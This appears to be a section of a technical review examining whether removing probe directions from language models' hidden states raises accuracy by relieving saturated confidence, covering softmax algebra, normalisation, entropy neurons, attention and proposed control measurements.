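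Punglia and colleagues tested this kind of edit on Qwen2.5-7B with 37 settings, each applied unchanged to all 11 languages. They also counted how often the model replied in the language of the question. The table shows the unedited model and the two best settings.

| Setting | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
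| Highest score on both | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The setting that raised accuracy most made the model much worse at the task as posed, because it often switched to another language. Changing the prompt had a similar effect without editing any hidden states. When the worked examples in the prompt were in English instead of the language of the question, accuracy rose by 1.8 points and the share of replies in the right language fell by 65. (Punglia and colleagues note that these tests used a different procedure from that of Zhao and colleagues, who had reported no such loss for Qwen 2.5 7B.)

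The edits didn't erase information about the language either. After Punglia and colleagues fully removed the estimated directions from a layer, new probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. But the removal can shift the hidden states. The directions come from differences between the languages' averages, so much of the hidden states' component along them should be the same for every question in a given language. Zhao and colleagues' plots show the states for other languages moving towards those for English.

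This suggests that the model may have gained by moving into a language it reasons better in, not by losing noise. To test this, researchers could replace the component with its average for the language of the question. Most of the gain should remain if varying noise was the problem, but it should disappear if the gain came from shifting the states towards English.

The 512-token limit on replies could also explain some of the rise. In the unedited runs, 79% of Telugu replies and 37% of Bengali replies reached it. The same reasoning usually takes fewer tokens in English, so switching to English could raise accuracy by letting the model finish.

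Removing a single direction raised the combined score by 1.60 points in one setting. But only 3 of the 37 settings improved that score at all, and only one difference from the unedited model remained significant after correction for the number of settings. Punglia and colleagues chose the best setting on the same questions they used to evaluate it, and they say the gain needs to be confirmed on new questions.

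## Whether the removed direction carried noise that saturated confidence

Another possible explanation for a rise in accuracy is that the removed direction had made the model too confident. The hypothesis makes these claims:

- Hidden states vary along the probe direction in a way that has nothing to do with the right answer.
- This variation pushes the model's output probabilities towards 0 or 1, which is what "saturated" means here.
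- Removing the direction relieves the saturation and lets better evidence elsewhere in the hidden state decide the answer.

The idea that the removed direction carried noise that saturated confidence is a later interpretation of amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues did not propose it, and no other published study appears to have proposed or tested it. Some of it can be checked with algebra.

### Confidence does not determine the top answer

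A language model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax formula. If z_v is the logit of word v, its probability is

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u)

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number. Multiplying every logit by a positive factor does change the probabilities, but the highest logit stays the highest.

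With two candidate answers, the probability of the leading one is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its lead in logits. A lead of 4 gives 98% confidence. Halving all the logits reduces this to 88%, and doubling them raises it to 99.97%. The same answer leads in all three cases, so saturation at the output can't change accuracy by itself, as long as the model gives its top answer.

Reducing confidence can change measures of performance other than accuracy, such as log loss, which is −ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of the correct answer. When a wrong answer's logit is 4 higher than the correct answer's, the log loss is 4.0, and halving the logits reduces it to 2.1. A study that measured log loss could therefore report an improvement from reduced confidence even if no answer had changed.

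Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, describe a real case of severe saturation. They gave LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, maths problems with some letters swapped. The swaps reduced its accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Rescaling the confidence scores cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.610 to 0.133. Rescaling didn't change the answers, and the scores were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.575 before and after).

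Confidence can affect accuracy when a model doesn't simply give its top answer. If it samples from its probabilities, scaling the logits changes how often it picks the leading candidate. Diffusion models first fill in the positions they are most confident about. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, notes that scaling logits can change which of several examples has the highest confidence when there are more than two candidates. The same is true of positions in a text, so scaling could change the order in which a diffusion model fills them in, and therefore its answer. Neither case applies to BERT's results, which count only its top prediction for one word.

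### Removing a component that the output layer ignores

Most language models normalise the final hidden state before computing logits. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales the state to a fixed length and then applies learned weights that are the same for every input. A component that doesn't contribute to the logits can still affect confidence, because increasing its size shrinks the components that do contribute.

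Suppose the hidden state consists of a component of size 3 that the output layer does not use and a perpendicular remainder of size 4 that it does. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Normalisation rescales the state to a fixed length, so the remainder makes up 4/5 of that length before the component is removed and all of it afterwards. Removal therefore makes the remainder, and every logit, 5/4 = 1.25 times as large. A logit margin of 2 between two candidates becomes 2.5, which raises the model's confidence from 88% to 92%.

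Removing the ignored component made the model more confident without changing its answer. The component had been keeping confidence down, which is the opposite of what the saturation hypothesis predicts.

The direction of the effect is general. Projecting out a direction never makes a hidden state longer, because

|h'|² = |h|² − (h·ŵ)²

If the direction holds a fraction f of the squared length, removing it just before RMSNorm enlarges the rest by 1/√(1 − f). In the example, f is 0.36. A typical direction in a hidden state with 768 entries holds only 1/768 of the squared length, and removing it would enlarge the logits by less than 0.1%. (An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries. The same result holds if the entries of the removed direction average to zero.)

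The answer can change if the output layer adds fixed offsets, because normalisation doesn't rescale them. Suppose the correct answer gets 4 from the hidden state and no offset, while a rival gets 3 from the hidden state and an offset of 1.2. The rival leads 4.2 to 4. If removing the direction multiplies the hidden state's contributions by 1.25, the correct answer leads 5 to 4.95. Accuracy would rise here because the hidden state's contributions had grown relative to the offsets, not because the model had become less confident.

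The erasure raised BERT's accuracy, so it must have changed the order of some candidates. An erasure that changed only BERT's confidence would have scaled all the logits together and left accuracy unchanged. Normalisation can't explain the rise if, as Elazar and colleagues describe it, the edited state goes straight to a matrix multiplication, because removing a component that the matrix ignores would then change nothing.

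BERT's probabilities also hardly changed, with an average KL divergence of 0.01 after each phrase-boundary erasure. For a word with 99% probability and only one alternative, a divergence of that size corresponds to a drop to about 97%. A few words could have changed more, but an average this low rules out a large drop in confidence across the whole test.

### Entropy neurons

Some language models do regulate their confidence through the final normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer, each of which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. A few of these vectors are long but barely affect the logits directly. Earlier researchers had named these units entropy neurons, because they affect the entropy of the output:

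H = −Σᵥ p_v ln p_v

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word and high when it spreads probability over many.

In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference to the effect on loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect. In Llama 2 7B, similar neurons changed entropy but rarely changed the top prediction.

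In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing the varying scale in GPT-2's normalisation with a constant and briefly retraining the models. Fixing the three main entropy neurons at their average activity raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the retrained model. The retrained model was more confident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53 and calibration error up from about 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

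Only some of the directions that the output layer ignores work this way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined such directions in Gemma 2 2B. Removing some of them changed entropy much more than removing random features did, which the paper attributes to RMSNorm. Removing others had a negligible effect.

Entropy neurons also may not explain the largest differences in confidence between models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, even though their confidence differs. The paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. But this comparison covers the neurons' weights, and their activity could still differ between the models.

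Interfering with confidence neurons can also change a few of a model's answers, but in one experiment the changes made models repeat more false statements. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement and asked them to complete it again, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They then fixed 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 at their average activity. On prompts where the model had given neither the false answer nor the one it had learned in training, it switched to the false answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons. Llama 3 8B switched 6.2% of the time.

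Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that affect confidence by changing the order of the candidates. These token frequency neurons add or subtract an amount proportional to the logarithm of each word's frequency from its logit. This moves the model's predictions towards or away from overall word frequencies, which the model tends to rely on when it is uncertain. Removing a direction with this role could raise accuracy if the model leaned too heavily on common words. The gain would then come from removing a bias towards certain answers, as with the constant offsets discussed earlier, rather than from reducing saturation.

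### How saturated attention could change answers

Saturation earlier in the network can change the top answer. For each token, an attention layer scores other tokens, converts the scores into weights with the softmax formula, and takes a weighted average of their information. All the weights affect that average, so sharpening or flattening them can change the result even if the same token keeps the largest weight.

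Suppose a model attends to three tokens. One contributes −1, which favours the wrong answer, and the others contribute +1 each. If all three attention scores are 0, the tokens get equal weights, the weighted average is +0.33 and the model answers correctly. If noise along some direction adds 1 to the misleading token's score, that token's weight rises to 0.58, the average falls to −0.15 and the model answers wrongly. If the noise adds 5, the weight is 0.99 and the average is −0.97. Removing the direction restores equal weights and the correct answer.

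This version of the hypothesis is coherent. Noise unrelated to the right answer saturates a probability distribution, and removing it lets better evidence determine the answer. In the example, removing the noise could only help, because noise that favoured one of the helpful tokens instead would leave the answer correct. But if two of the three tokens were misleading, noise would sometimes produce the right answer by favouring the helpful token, and removing it could lower accuracy. Accuracy rises overall only if the undistorted average is right more often than the distorted one.

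Normalisation is again evidence against the hypothesis, because most current models also normalise hidden states before each attention layer. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each token. If both tokens' hidden states have a component of size 3 that does not affect the attention score and a remainder of size 4, removing that component multiplies both vectors by 1.25, assuming no fixed offsets. The score then grows by a factor of about 1.56, which makes attention sharper. Removing a direction could therefore relieve saturated attention only if the direction itself had contributed to the scores.

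Saturated attention can't explain the rise in BERT's accuracy, because Elazar and colleagues erased the phrase boundaries from the last layer, and no attention layer follows it. Saturation could still explain gains from edits to earlier layers, such as when Zhao and colleagues removed language directions from the middle of their models. Showing that it does would require measuring the attention weights before and after the removal.

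### Directions that track correctness and confidence

The saturation hypothesis also requires a direction that affects confidence but carries no information about which answer is right, and the directions that probes find rarely separate confidence from correctness so completely.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's hidden states before it began to answer, then computed the difference between the averages for questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. A direction computed this way from trivia questions also predicted success on other factual questions, but not on maths word problems. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being instructed to, and these replies correlated strongly with position along the direction, so a direction found from correctness labels can also track confidence.

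Carmichael measured the overlap with confidence using probes that predicted a model's loss on each token from its middle layers. In GPT-2 Small, the probe's score correlated with the loss at 0.549. Controlling for confidence, measured as the model's highest output probability, reduced this to 0.283, and also controlling for the length of the hidden state made almost no further difference. Across 13 models, the two controls accounted for 57.7% of the probes' signal on average. Removing a correctness probe's direction may therefore also remove information about confidence, and a change in the model's behaviour could come from losing either kind of information.

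Interventions also tend to affect confidence and accuracy together. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly, and used that prediction as a measure of confidence. They disabled layers, and in a separate experiment blanked out parts of the question and restored hidden states one location at a time. In eight models, accuracy and the probe's prediction responded largely to the same interventions. Some agreement is expected because the probe was trained to predict accuracy. A layer could also contain separate directions for confidence and correctness, so disabling it could affect both.

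Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, conclude that Qwen2.5 7B probably represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. One of their ridge probes predicted how often the model answered a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it stated when asked. The cosine between the two probe directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

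The probe directions are weak evidence for this, because their weights partly reflect the noise each probe has to cancel. Computing the directions as differences between average hidden states gave different results. When the model only had to state its confidence, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. In that setting, pushing the model along the stated-confidence direction also lowered its accuracy. The relationship between the two directions therefore depends on the task and on how researchers compute them.

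Stated confidence also differs from the probabilities in the saturation hypothesis. A model can write "I am 60% confident" while assigning each word of that sentence a probability near 1.

The same distinction limits what we can learn from removing refusal directions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with versions whose weights another developer had edited to remove the direction associated with refusing requests. The models predicted whether share prices would rise or fall and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Average stated confidence fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma model and rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen model. Both changes were larger than chance would explain, so this kind of removal can raise or lower stated confidence. The comparison didn't include models with random directions removed, so the changes may not be specific to the refusal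 direction.

Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions are involved. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) used a probe to predict the difference between whether an answer was right and the probability the model had given it. The predictions improved gradually as the probe used more principal components of the hidden states, and were still improving at 100. The paper concludes that the information is spread over many dimensions. But a single direction can overlap with many principal components, which would produce the same gradual improvement.

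*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for correctness worked best with only two to eight dimensions, chosen to covary with the labels. Adding more made the probes worse. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, which the paper attributes to variation that is uninformative about correctness. This variation hurt a new probe that had to learn from a limited number of labels. The result doesn't show that the same variation hurt the language model's own later layers or made them overconfident, as the saturation hypothesis proposes.

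Yadav and colleagues came closer to testing whether a confidence direction affects accuracy. They pushed LLaDA's hidden states along the direction of a correctness probe and measured the probability of the answer the model had already given. Pushing towards "correct" lowered that probability, whether or not the answer was right, while random pushes of the same size raised it by a much smaller amount. But even the probe direction had a tiny effect, changing the log-probability by about 0.013 over the whole range of strengths, a relative change in probability of roughly 1%. When the model generated new answers to 100 questions under the same pushes, accuracy did not clearly change. The experiment added a direction instead of removing one, and it barely reduced the model's confidence, so it doesn't rule out an effect from fully relieving saturation.

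### Measurements that would decide

To decide between the explanations, researchers need the logits for every example before and after the removal. They can then compare accuracy, entropy, log loss, calibration error and margins. The table gives the result expected under each explanation, assuming the model was overconfident before the removal.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Entropy | Log loss and calibration error | Margins |
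|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal relieves saturation at the output only | Unchanged | Rises | Fall | Shrink towards zero, but none change sign |
| Output layer ignored the component before final normalisation | Unchanged, apart from fixed offsets | Falls | Rise | Grow away from zero, but none change sign |
| Noise saturated attention | Rises | Rises if attention had also saturated the output | Usually fall | Some change sign, mostly from negative to positive |
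| Model misused a property | Rises | Could rise or fall | Usually fall | Rise where the property favoured a wrong answer and fall where it favoured the right one |
| Constant offset favoured one answer | Rises | Could rise or fall | Usually fall | Fall where the favoured answer is correct and rise elsewhere |
| Chance | Rises no more than after random removals | Any change | Any change | Repairs and breaks about equally likely |

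A drop in log loss or calibration error doesn't by itself show that confidence was saturated, because correcting wrong answers for any reason tends to lower both. If a model's average confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy rises from 74% to 84%, the gap between them falls from 21 points to 11.

A useful baseline leaves the hidden states unchanged and multiplies the original model's logits by a single factor, chosen so that the average entropy matches that of the edited model. This reproduces the average change in confidence without changing any top answer. If the edited model has a lower log loss than the rescaled one, removing the direction improved the predictions more than a uniform reduction in confidence does. The entire rise in accuracy must come from changes in the order of the candidates, and the margins show where these occurred.

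Researchers can test whether attention was responsible by recording the attention weights from the unedited model and reusing them after the removal, much as Stolfo and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed. If accuracy no longer rises, the gain depended on changes in attention. The entropy of the attention weights would then show whether the removal flattened them, as the saturation hypothesis predicts, or only moved attention to different tokens.

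All these measurements need the same comparison with random directions of equal variance. Jiang used 200 such directions in some tests, and the probe direction did more damage than any of them, which would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time. For measuring confidence, the random directions should also have a similar average squared component, which includes any constant offset, because normalisation depends on the total length of the hidden state.

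Removing random directions raises accuracy slightly often enough to matter. Liu's ten random erasures raised it slightly on average, although the worst lowered it by 2.0 points. Researchers should also choose the layer and strength of an edit on separate data, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) does for its steering experiments.

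The saturation hypothesis would gain support if removing a probe direction raised accuracy and flattened attention more than removing matched random directions did, and if the accuracy gain disappeared when researchers held the attention weights fixed. The direction would also have to be unrelated to the right answer, which researchers could check by resampling the activations' component along it.
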